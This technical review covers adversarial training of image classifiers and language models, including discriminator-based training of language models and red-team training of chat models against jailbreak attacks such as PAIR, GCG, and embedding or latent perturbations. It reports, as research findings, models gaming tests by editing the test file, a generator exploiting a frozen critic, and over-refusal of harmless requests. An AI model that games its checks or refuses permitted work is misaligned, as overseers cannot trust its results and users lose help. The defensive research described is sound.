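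### Generated training data

More images are the most direct remedy for memorization. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared when they added 500,000 images from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. But its owners withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, asked whether a generative model could take its place, even if that model had learned only from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Their method has three steps:

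1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the original training images.
2. Generate a large set of new images and let the ordinary classifier label them.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

They compared a million images from each of five sources: the GANs BigGAN and StyleGAN2, the variational autoencoder VDVAE, the diffusion model DDPM, and a normal distribution fitted to the pixels of each class. The normal distribution was the simplest source and produces little more than colored blurs. Robust accuracy in the table is in percent, at the best mixture of real and generated images. These figures and the later CIFAR-10 figures are for a max-norm budget of 8/255 under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger set of attacks. The third column gives the share of generated images that are closer, in Inception features, to another generated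 image than to any real one. An ideal generator would score about a third, because the comparison used equal numbers of generated, training and test images.

| Source of extra images | FID | Closest to another generated image (%) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44 |
| Normal distribution per class | 117.62 | 99.65 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.89 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.22 | 55.99 |
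| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.65 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.54 | 60.73 |

BigGAN's images were barely more useful than the blurs. They resembled one another, so they were either unrealistic or repetitive, and repetition would be consistent with partial mode collapse. StyleGAN2 did much better, but DDPM gained another 2.6 points despite a slightly worse FID. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had memorized some of its training images and that DDPM covered the real data more fully. Both differences were small by their measures. For coverage, 48.3% of test images were the closest test image to at least one StyleGAN2 image, compared with 49.1% for DDPM. The robustness result is therefore evidence that DDPM's images were more useful, but it does less to explain why.

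The labels did not have to be very accurate. When an ordinary classifier with only 74.47% accuracy labeled the DDPM images, robust accuracy was still 58.15%.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a 70-layer network for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.10%, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture without generated images. With one million images, that architecture reached 63.58%. A much smaller 18-layer network reached 58.50% with the 100 million images, more than the 70-layer network achieved without generated images.

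Later work used better diffusion models and larger scale. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang et al., 2023) reached 70.69%, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reached 73.71%. *LipNeXt* (2026) also achieved its best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with diffusion-generated images.

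## Language models trained against a learned discriminator

A GAN discriminator trains an image generator by passing back a gradient for every pixel, which works because a pixel's value can change slightly. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, and no token is a slightly altered version of another, so backpropagation cannot carry the discriminator's gradient from the finished text to the weights that produced it. For years this kept GANs from competing with ordinary language models. Since 2025, researchers have returned to training language models against a discriminator by using its score as a reward, and they have needed many of the old GAN stabilizers.

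In these systems, the language model learns to imitate the answers of a human expert or a stronger model, and the discriminator learns to tell the imitations from the originals. The results are evidence about whether two language models can train against each other stably. They do not measure robustness to attack, because nobody in these experiments tries to make the trained model misbehave.

### From a gradient to a reward

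Write $\pi_\theta(y)$ for the probability that a generator with weights $\theta$ produces the text $y$, and $R(y)$ for the discriminator's score. The gradient of the average score is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The right side contains the score but not its gradient, so the generator can be trained by sampling texts from it, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

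Most recent systems do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last less likely. The middle two match the average, so they don't affect the update. Some versions also divide the differences by the group's standard deviation.

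A reward carries much less information than a gradient. The discriminator's gradient for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 entries, one for each value the generator could change. A language model usually receives a single number as the reward for an answer of several hundred tokens, and that number doesn't show which words lowered it.

An overtrained discriminator slows the generator's learning, as it does in image GANs trained with the original loss. If it gives every generated answer a probability between 0.001 and 0.002 of being real, the differences within the group are tiny, and so are the generator's updates. Dividing these differences by the group's standard deviation restores the size of the updates but also amplifies any noise in the scores. The non-saturating GAN loss similarly replaced vanishing gradients with erratic ones.

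### Early text GANs

Gulrajani and colleagues avoided sampling in a small WGAN-GP experiment. Their generator produced 32 characters at once and gave the critic its probabilities for each character instead of a definite choice, so the gradient could pass through. SeqGAN (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) first trained the generator on next-word prediction, then sampled text from it and used the discriminator's score as a reward. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia and colleagues, 2018) showed that text GANs had gained quality by giving up variety. An ordinary language model can do the same by sampling its most likely words more often, and at equal variety it wrote better text than the GANs. Training against a discriminator worked better in robotics, where Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (2016) trained simulated robots to move in ways that a discriminator could not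 distinguish from an expert's.

### One round of RARO

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained language models to reason using only questions and expert answers. Their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), needs no program to check answers and no examples of expert reasoning. A single network plays both roles. As the generator, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it receives the question with two answers, reasons about them, and either picks the one it takes to be the expert's or declares a tie. On math problems, one round goes as follows:

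1. Draw a batch of questions with their expert answers.
2. The generator writes 16 answers to each question.
3. The critic compares each of these with the expert's answer, without seeing the generator's reasoning. The generator earns 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.
4. Assemble a training set for the critic. Half of the pairs are new, and half come from a replay buffer that stores the answers from all earlier rounds.
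5. The critic judges these pairs and earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a mistake.
6. One GRPO update changes the shared weights using both sets of rewards, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Ties matter most when the generator has become good. If two answers are equally convincing, a critic that has to choose is right half the time, and the generator's reward is 0 or 1 at random. A tie gives the critic a reward of 0.55, more than the 0.5 it would average by guessing, so it does best to choose only when its chance of being right is above 55%. The generator receives 0.6 for every tie. After roughly 150 training steps, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70% of comparisons.

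Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested each version on DeepMath, a collection of varied math problems.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3 |
| Separate networks for generator and critic | 39.4 |
| No ties | 38.6 |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9 |
| Critic does not reason before its verdict | 35.9 |
| No replay buffer | 35.4 |

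The original model scored 29.6%, compared with 35.7% after fine-tuning on the expert answers and 50.9% after reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. Without replay, the adversarial game was therefore no better than fine-tuning.

The test set has only 635 problems, so each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. The difference between two figures has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points if their errors are independent. The drop from removing replay is a little over two of these larger standard deviations, but the drop from removing ties is at most one. These estimates leave out variation between training runs.

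The training curves are stronger evidence. Without replay, the critic's reward began to swing sharply after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the generator cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Eventually the critic output a tie every time, and learning stopped. When the critic judged answers one at a time, the generator's reward became much noisier.

The full method did not remove all instability. When a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write poetry, both rewards oscillated, although the poems improved overall. GPT-5, as judge, chose the model's poem over the human original 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the best alternative method at that size.

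### Four related systems

Others have trained language models against a discriminator for distillation, in which a small student model learns from a stronger teacher. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which needs only the teacher's written answers. In the main experiments, these came from GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) later changed which student answers GAD's discriminator trains on.

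The other two systems evaluate more than the source of an answer. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) presents VARL, a method that combines the discriminator with an automatic check. For example, a bug fix must pass its tests and look like something a human programmer would write. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces R-AIRL, which learns to score the reasoning that leads to an answer, in some versions token by token.

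### Pairwise comparison

GAD trains its discriminator with the pairwise loss of a relativistic GAN. It pairs the student's answer $G(x)$ with the teacher's answer to the same prompt $x$, so the discriminator cannot separate them by topic. Image GANs instead pair real and generated images at random. The student's reward is $D(G(x))$. Subtracting the teacher's score would not change the student's update, because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and the teacher's score is the same for all of them.

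The table gives the results of Ye and colleagues for students with 3 and 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the answers, and a score of 50 means it rated the student's as highly as its own. The LMSYS test prompts come from the same source as the training prompts.

| Student | Version | LMSYS | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3 billion | GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
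| 3 billion | GAD with the ordinary GAN loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3 billion | GAD with a 7-billion discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| 7 billion | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7 billion | GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 billion | GAD without generator warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7 billion | GAD without discriminator warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7 billion | GAD with a 14-billion discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |

With the ordinary GAN loss, GAD kept less than a third of its advantage over fine-tuning. The pairwise loss therefore helped in both GAD and RARO, but mainly by making the reward steadier, whereas its main benefit in image GANs was recovering missing modes. In a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues, the GAD student concentrated on the modes it could reach, while fine-tuning spread the student's output over all of them. They regard this concentration as an advantage for a small student. A judge that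 scores one answer at a time would not detect the lost variety. Caccia and colleagues had found the same weakness in the evaluation of earlier text GANs.

### Warm-up and balance

GAD begins with a warm-up that fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers and trains the discriminator to compare the two models' answers. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up left the 7-billion-parameter student slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Skipping the student's warm-up also hurt, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the discriminator being able to tell the two models apart too easily. Using a discriminator larger than the student did not help.

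SeqGAN pretrained both networks before adversarial training. The code released with WGAN also gave the critic extra steps at the start, 100 for each of the first 25 generator updates. VARL and R-AIRL first train the discriminator alone, for 20 and 250 steps respectively. R-AIRL then gives the discriminator three updates for every generator update, much as WGAN gave its critic five. VARL instead limits its discriminator, updating it only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%. Neither choice has a published comparison with the alternative, so these methods don't establish which network usually needs help.

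When Ye and colleagues trained the discriminator first and then froze it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. GAD showed no such failure over thousands of steps. A related system, *RLAC* (2025), had a similar result, although it is not based on imitation. Its critic names a likely error, and an outside tool checks whether the error is real. In its programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. These systems are therefore stable because the discriminator or critic keeps adapting, and it may still be easy to fool at any one moment.

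### Replay and historical averaging

GAN researchers used either earlier weights or earlier outputs to stabilize training. Salimans and colleagues proposed historical averaging, which penalizes each network for moving away from the average of its earlier weights. Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) instead kept a buffer of old generated images and used it to fill half of each discriminator batch. The language-model systems have adopted the second method. RARO's buffer covers the whole run, while R-AIRL's holds the 50 most recent batches. VARL draws half of its generated examples from recent answers and half from a random sample of all earlier ones.

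Ma and colleagues tested replay most directly. They stored the latest 4,096 pairs of teacher and student answers, about 16 steps' worth, and drew half of each discriminator batch from them without changing the batch size. The student still learned only from its new answers. Replay raised the average score across four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD, depending on the student and the judge. With one of the three judges, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.2 after fine-tuning, 48.7 with GAD and 49.9 with GAD and replay, so replay added more than adversarial training alone. Scores were higher with replay in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these combinations share prompts and models and are not independent.

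The discriminator was also steadier with replay. In one run of 748 updates, its accuracy on new pairs fell below 50% once with replay and six times without it. The standard deviation of that accuracy fell from 0.087 to 0.068.

Ma and colleagues explain this with a formula for the best possible score under the pairwise loss:

$$D^*(y)=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{q(y)}+\text{constant}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the student answers that the discriminator trains on. Suppose the teacher uses two phrasings equally often, and the student swings between using the first 80% of the time and using the second 80% of the time. Without replay, the best discriminator gives the rarer phrasing a lead of $\log 4$, or 1.39, and reverses that lead whenever the student swings. If half of the student answers come from a pool in which both phrasings are equally common, the lead is only $\log(0.65/0.35)$,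 or 0.62. The reward therefore overreacts less to the student's latest change. The drawback is bias, because a pool of outdated answers can keep penalizing a habit that the student has already corrected.

Replay does not damp rotation in the way a gradient penalty does. In the Dirac-GAN it even makes the cycling worse. Suppose half of the generated samples come from a short time $s$ earlier, when the generator was at about $\theta+sf'(0)\psi$. Near the equilibrium, the discriminator's slope then changes at the rate

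$$\dot\psi\approx f'(0)\,\theta+\frac{s}{2}f'(0)^2\,\psi$$

The last term pushes the slope away from 0, whereas R1 adds $-\gamma\psi$, which pulls it back toward 0. Historical averaging is more like R1 because it pulls the slope toward its past average, which is close to 0 once the players have circled a few times.

Replay must therefore help language models in a different way, probably by preventing the discriminator from forgetting. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator is a single slope, so it cannot store anything about individual samples. A language-model discriminator can learn a separate low score for each kind of output the generator has produced to fool it, but only while examples of that kind remain in its training data.

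### Bounded scores

VARL's reward is the discriminator's probability that an answer is human-written if the answer passes the automatic check, and 0 if it fails. Damani and colleagues chose the probability because it always lies between 0 and 1. If the reward used the log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, instead, a correct answer with $D=0.1$ would get −2.2 and a wrong answer would still get 0, so the generator would get a higher reward by failing the check. Log-odds also have no upper or lower limit, which makes the updates noisier.

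The first GANs had bounded scores too. WGAN could drop the bound because its limit on the critic's slope also limited how far apart two scores could be. The language systems have no slope limit, so there is more reason to bound their scores directly.

The evidence that bounding matters is mixed. R-AIRL uses log-odds and clips them to a fixed range. In a test on grade-school math problems, Fanconi and colleagues got between 52% and 58% accuracy with five different clipping ranges and 58% with no clipping. Unlike VARL, their version of GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. This removes the rewards' overall scale, so clipping probably had little further effect.

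VARL's results show that a well-behaved discriminator can keep a model's outputs closer to human ones than an automatic check alone does. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the fixes stayed about as small as human ones. Reinforcement learning with the tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the whole program. In story writing, the win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Stories from training on the judge's verdict alone won slightly more often, but more than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human mix of tones, so in this case the adversarial reward preserved variety.

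In a third task, the model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did so in over 96% of cases, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, compared with 1% for VARL. Under VARL, cheating became more common around step 30 and then almost disappeared. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating was frequent, the discriminator learned to recognize it as a sign of generated answers. They caution that this depends on demonstrations that mostly show good behavior, and say that engineering reduced the training instability but did not eliminate it.

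### What the discriminator sees

A discriminator can also destabilize training by learning a shortcut. When VARL's discriminator received full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of generated stories swung widely during training. Giving it short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier and raised the reward. This is similar to using image discriminators that take features from a frozen, pretrained network instead of raw pixels.

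Fanconi and colleagues changed the labels instead. If every expert solution is labeled positive and every generated one negative, the discriminator can succeed by recognizing the expert's style. R-AIRL therefore also labels a generated solution positive when its final answer matches the expert's. This raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on grade-school math from 31% to 56%, a far larger effect than any choice of clipping range had. The new labels also make the method less purely imitative, because they depend on a simple check of the final answer against the expert's.

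More detailed feedback can give worse results. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same problems, R-AIRL reached 85.8% when the discriminator scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 70.1%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the poor token-level result to errors in individual token scores, which make the reward noisier, and suggest trying a Wasserstein loss.

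### The missing smoothness constraints

None of these five training recipes includes an input-gradient penalty or spectral normalization, the two most successful constraints on image discriminators. Their designers give no reason, but the switch from gradients to rewards may explain the omission. An image generator is updated using the discriminator's gradient, so a steep gradient leads directly to a large, erratic update. A language model receives only the scores of complete texts, so two discriminators that give the same score to every possible text provide identical rewards, however steep they are between the points that those texts occupy.

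Spectral normalization is also a problem because the discriminators start from pretrained language models, and dividing every weight matrix by its norm would change what those models compute. Even then, the attention layers would not have a Lipschitz constant. RARO's critic is a harder case still because it generates reasoning as sampled tokens before its verdict, so backpropagation cannot give an exact gradient of the verdict with respect to the input.

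The computation required is a weaker explanation. Lin, Xia and colleagues used a noise-based version of R1 for video, and a developer could apply it to the token embeddings in GAD, VARL or R-AIRL. This might still reduce how much the discriminator memorizes its training texts, but much of the flattening would happen at points in embedding space that don't correspond to any text.

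## Language models trained against an attacker

Some developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests more reliably by perturbing their token embeddings, even though the perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text. As with image classifiers, the attacker searches for a new perturbation within a size limit for each example. Other developers train a second language model to write hostile prompts. Because both models are then learning, the problems of GAN training can return, including mode collapse.

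### Virtual adversarial training

Smoothing a model with small attacks is older than most GAN fixes. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, added a penalty to a classifier's loss for the quantity

$$\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\left(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x+r)\right)$$

which measures how much the class probabilities can change when the input moves by $r$. An ordinary attack needs the correct label to know which loss to raise. This one compares the model only with itself, so it also works on unlabeled examples.

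The divergence has its minimum of zero at $r=0$, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show which direction to attack. For small $r$, the divergence is approximately $\frac12 r^\top Hr$, where the matrix $H$ describes its curvature. The worst direction is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue, and *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (2019) explains that power iteration approximates it. In *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), computing the penalty's gradient takes at most two pairs of forward and backward passes. Miyato later used power iteration for spectral normalization.

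In a two-class model where the correct class has probability $p$ and its score leads by $s$, the virtual adversarial training penalty is roughly $\frac12\varepsilon^2p(1-p)\|\nabla_x s\|^2$. This is a squared gradient penalty on the score, like R1, but it weakens as the model becomes confident. At $s=5$ the factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.007. A squared penalty on the gradient of the loss would have a factor of $(1-p)^2$, or about 0.00004, so it would weaken far more on confident examples. With a small addition, virtual adversarial training gave the best semi-supervised results of its time on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

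### SMART and FreeLB

*SMART* (2019) uses a penalty of this kind when fine-tuning pretrained language models. The objective is

$$F(\theta)=L(\theta)+\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),f_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

where $L$ is the task loss, $\delta$ changes the token embeddings and $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs. SMART's other component, a proximal term, prevents overly large updates. Each new set of weights minimizes $F(\theta)+\mu D(\theta,\theta_t)$, where $D$ grows as the model moves away from its previous version $\theta_t$.

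*SMART* reports better results on many language-understanding benchmarks. However, *BERTer* (2024) applied the smoothness penalty to three tasks and found that it improved accuracy only for paraphrase detection.

*FreeLB* (2019) also perturbs word embeddings, but minimizes the task loss on the perturbed inputs directly. It gets several perturbed versions of each example from one multi-step attack, so the extra variety takes no more computation than ordinary PGD training. It was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text. Adversarial training usually lowers an image classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, but *FreeLB* notes that it can improve both accuracy and robustness in language models.

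### Continuous attacks on chat models

Chat models need a different loss because the attacker wants a specific harmful answer, not just any mistake. R2D2, an earlier method, trained models on adversarial strings of real tokens, and finding each string took thousands of passes through the model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) searches for attacks in the embedding space instead.

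For each harmful prompt $x$, the training data contain a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attack takes ten gradient steps to make $\hat y$ more likely. It may change every token's embedding by up to $\varepsilon$ in Euclidean norm, which was 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. With the perturbation $\delta$ fixed, their CAT method minimizes

$$-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

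plus the ordinary loss on helpful conversations. The second term could fall without limit as $\hat y$ becomes less likely, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to keep training from pushing either term too far. The helpful conversations keep the model from refusing everything.

A second method, CAPO, needs no helpful conversations. Let $h$ be how much training has raised the log-probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer. CAPO minimizes $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, so the refusal only has to gain a fixed amount, which is 2 when $\beta=0.25$. The attack perturbs only the input of the model being trained. When Xhonneux and colleagues also perturbed the input of the original model, which serves as the reference, training became unstable, perhaps because the reference no longer gave sensible probabilities for the refusal.

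One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2. On the Zephyr model, PAIR, an automated attack that produces readable prompts, succeeded on 10% of requests after CAT and 40% after R2D2. A small Phi-3 model trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests, which covered only 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning without perturbations gave no robustness, so the attack is essential. A single attack step worked about as well as ten, with a slightly worse trade-off in usefulness. One-step training can destroy an image classifier's robustness, but it did not do so here.

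Such small perturbations protect against real text attacks, which is surprising because they don't cover the token changes an attacker can make. Replacing a token with an unrelated one typically moves its embedding at least 14 times as far as the training budget allows. The perturbations probably work because a targeted embedding attack finds directions that lead toward harmful answers, and some text attacks push the model in the same directions. In support of this, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between losses under embedding attacks and under a token-level attack. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation is based on only about four models.

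### Attacks on internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the perturbation deeper into the network. They reasoned that internal activations represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so attacking them might expose unwanted behavior that fine-tuning had only suppressed. Their attacker used PGD to make the harmful answer more likely, and changed activations only at the prompt's token positions. Perturbing four evenly spaced layers worked best, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of each layer's perturbation.

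The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs for the trained models. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GCG is an attack that uses the model's gradients. The last row combines refusal training with attacks on both embeddings and activations, so it does not separate their effects.

| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | PAIR success | GCG success | Most successful of six attacks |
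|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 100.0 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 48.8 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 100.0 | 14.3 | 3.9 | 14.3 |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 61.3 | 99.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 6.8 |

Training had to preserve the model's ordinary behavior, so Sheshadri and colleagues either alternated adversarial training with fine-tuning on harmless conversations or penalized the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on those conversations. The KL penalty generally worked better. Training was unstable when they combined latent attacks with R2D2. They also tried an untargeted attacker, which only makes the refusal less likely, but training against it gave much worse protection against some attacks.

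Later tests found much more over-refusal. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated latent adversarial training on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The share of these that the models answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Liu, Jiang and colleagues were comparing latent adversarial training with their own method and may not have found its best settings. But XSTest is a harder test than the one Sheshadri and colleagues used, and a model that refuses almost everything will look very robust to attacks.

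Fixed attacks can also make a defense look stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense, to break 12 well-known defenses fully or substantially. It describes the testing of language-model defenses as worse than the testing of image classifiers a decade earlier. As with image classifiers, the success rate of a standard attack is therefore only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

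*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT adds some token-level attacks to continuous ones at a similar running time. The paper's own method, WARDEN, leaves the embedding attack unchanged and gives more weight to the hardest examples. The paper also cites a theoretical result that training on adversarial suffixes of length n protects against suffixes of length proportional to n². *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) applies continuous attacks to internal activations.

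These methods still aim to make a network stable around its training examples, but they use attacks instead of limiting the weights' spectral norms. SMART's proximal term resembles the KL penalty, except that its anchor moves during training instead of staying at the original model.

### Self-play with one model

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, trains one language model to play both attacker and defender. Each round has five steps:

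1. Draw a request, half of the time harmful and half of the time harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites it, trying to keep its intent.
3. The defender answers the rewritten version.
4. A judge model labels the prompt as harmful or harmless, and the answer as harmful or not and as a refusal or not.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the shared weights from both roles' rewards.

The defender earns one reward for giving an answer that isn't harmful and another for refusing harmful prompts or answering harmless ones. The attacker wins when the defender fails at these. Training has to include harmless requests, because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker also earns a reward for preserving the request's intent, and both roles earn a reward for keeping their private reasoning separate from their visible message.

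Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. They assume a zero-sum game in which refusing always earns 0 and unsafe answers earn less. Refusing everything would earn the defender 0, so its average at equilibrium must be at least 0. The attacker can't lower that average by switching to any single prompt, so the defender must earn at least 0 on every prompt. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means that the reward model rates the answer as safe. The extra rewards also make the real game slightly different from the one in the proof.

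To stabilize training, the method normalizes the attacker's and defender's rewards separately and mixes in fine-tuning on the original model's own answers. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found the separate normalization critical when one model learns from opposing signals. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the fine-tuning raised the win rate on a conversation benchmark from 21.0% to 38.1%, but it also raised attack success on WildJailbreak, a collection of hostile prompts, from 27.2% to 37.2%. Attack success was 74.2% for the original model and 50.5% when only the defender was trained, on a fixed set of attacks and with the same fine-tuning.

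The improvement was smaller against attacks that adapt. Training reduced PAIR's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter model from 30.5% to 18.5%, and that of an attack that unfolds over several messages from 88% to 80%.

### AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender shouldn't share weights, because a model that can write harmful attacks will also be unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains two separate models. It also avoids a zero-sum reward, under which the attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. The attacker wins only if the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful.

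A judge model compares two answers at a time and picks the better one, instead of scoring each alone. Both players learn by direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. This has the same form as the relativistic GAN loss, because it depends only on the difference between two scores.

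Paulus and colleagues also prove that the idealized game has a single equilibrium. The best answer to a given prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses that prompt, so the defender has a fixed target, unlike a GAN discriminator, whose best score at each point changes with the generator. But the proof treats every prompt separately and assumes the defender knows whether the original request was harmful. A real defender has to infer this from the prompt, and because its weights affect its answers to all prompts, it can forget an old defense while learning a new one. Replay buffers address the same problem in imitation training.

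AdvGame has no replay buffer. It keeps moving averages of both models' weights and uses the averaged models to generate the prompts and answers for training. This affects training, unlike weight averaging in GANs, because it slows the change in the data each model trains on. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Qwen2.5-7B on three collections of hostile prompts. Each of the last three rows changes one part of the full method.

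| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| DPO, attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| DPO, judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Removing weight averaging from AdvGame hurt performance most on all three collections. Training the attacker to succeed helped less, even though it makes the game adversarial. Most of AdvGame's advantage over the original model therefore comes from how it trains the defender.

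Paulus and colleagues found that training with GRPO was unstable and gave lower rewards, especially to the defender. But the GRPO version also used a judge that scored answers one at a time. The DPO version with that kind of judge did about as badly on HarmBench and worse on WildJailbreak, so the judge may explain much of GRPO's poor result. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning or rewards might improve GRPO's results.

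AdvGame also made adaptive attacks less successful. PAIR's success rate fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. GCG still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%. GCG produces unreadable strings, and the attacker in training writes only readable text, so the defender gets less training against strings like these.

### AdvGRPO

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, got GRPO to work with a method called AdvGRPO. As in AdvGame, attacker and defender are separate models. A judge gives each answer to a harmful request three marks from 0 to 10, for relevance $a$, harm $c$ and detail $d$. The attack reward is

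$$A=\frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

and the defender receives $1-A$. For harmless requests it receives $ad/100$. An irrelevant answer gives the attacker nothing, so gibberish doesn't pay. However, a harmless answer that is relevant and detailed still gives the attacker 0.5, so the formula discourages the defender from offering detailed, safe information on a dangerous topic.

One of AdvGRPO's three main stabilizers is to train the attacker alone at first, against a frozen model. When both players start untrained, the defender dominates because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. Nearly every attack then gets the same low reward, which leaves GRPO with almost nothing to learn from, much as an overtrained discriminator leaves a GAN's generator with little gradient.

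The opposite imbalance can also occur. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), one role corrupts part of a mathematical solution, and the other must still reach the right answer. The second role almost never succeeds at first, so the method adds a term that trains the model to imitate its own successful repairs.

AdvGRPO's second stabilizer normalizes each type of reward separately before adding them. Suppose two attacks score 0.9 and 0.1 for success, and 0.50 and 0.52 for prompt quality. In a plain sum, the difference in quality is negligible, but after separate normalization both rewards have the same spread. Finally, the players take turns training, with ten updates per turn.

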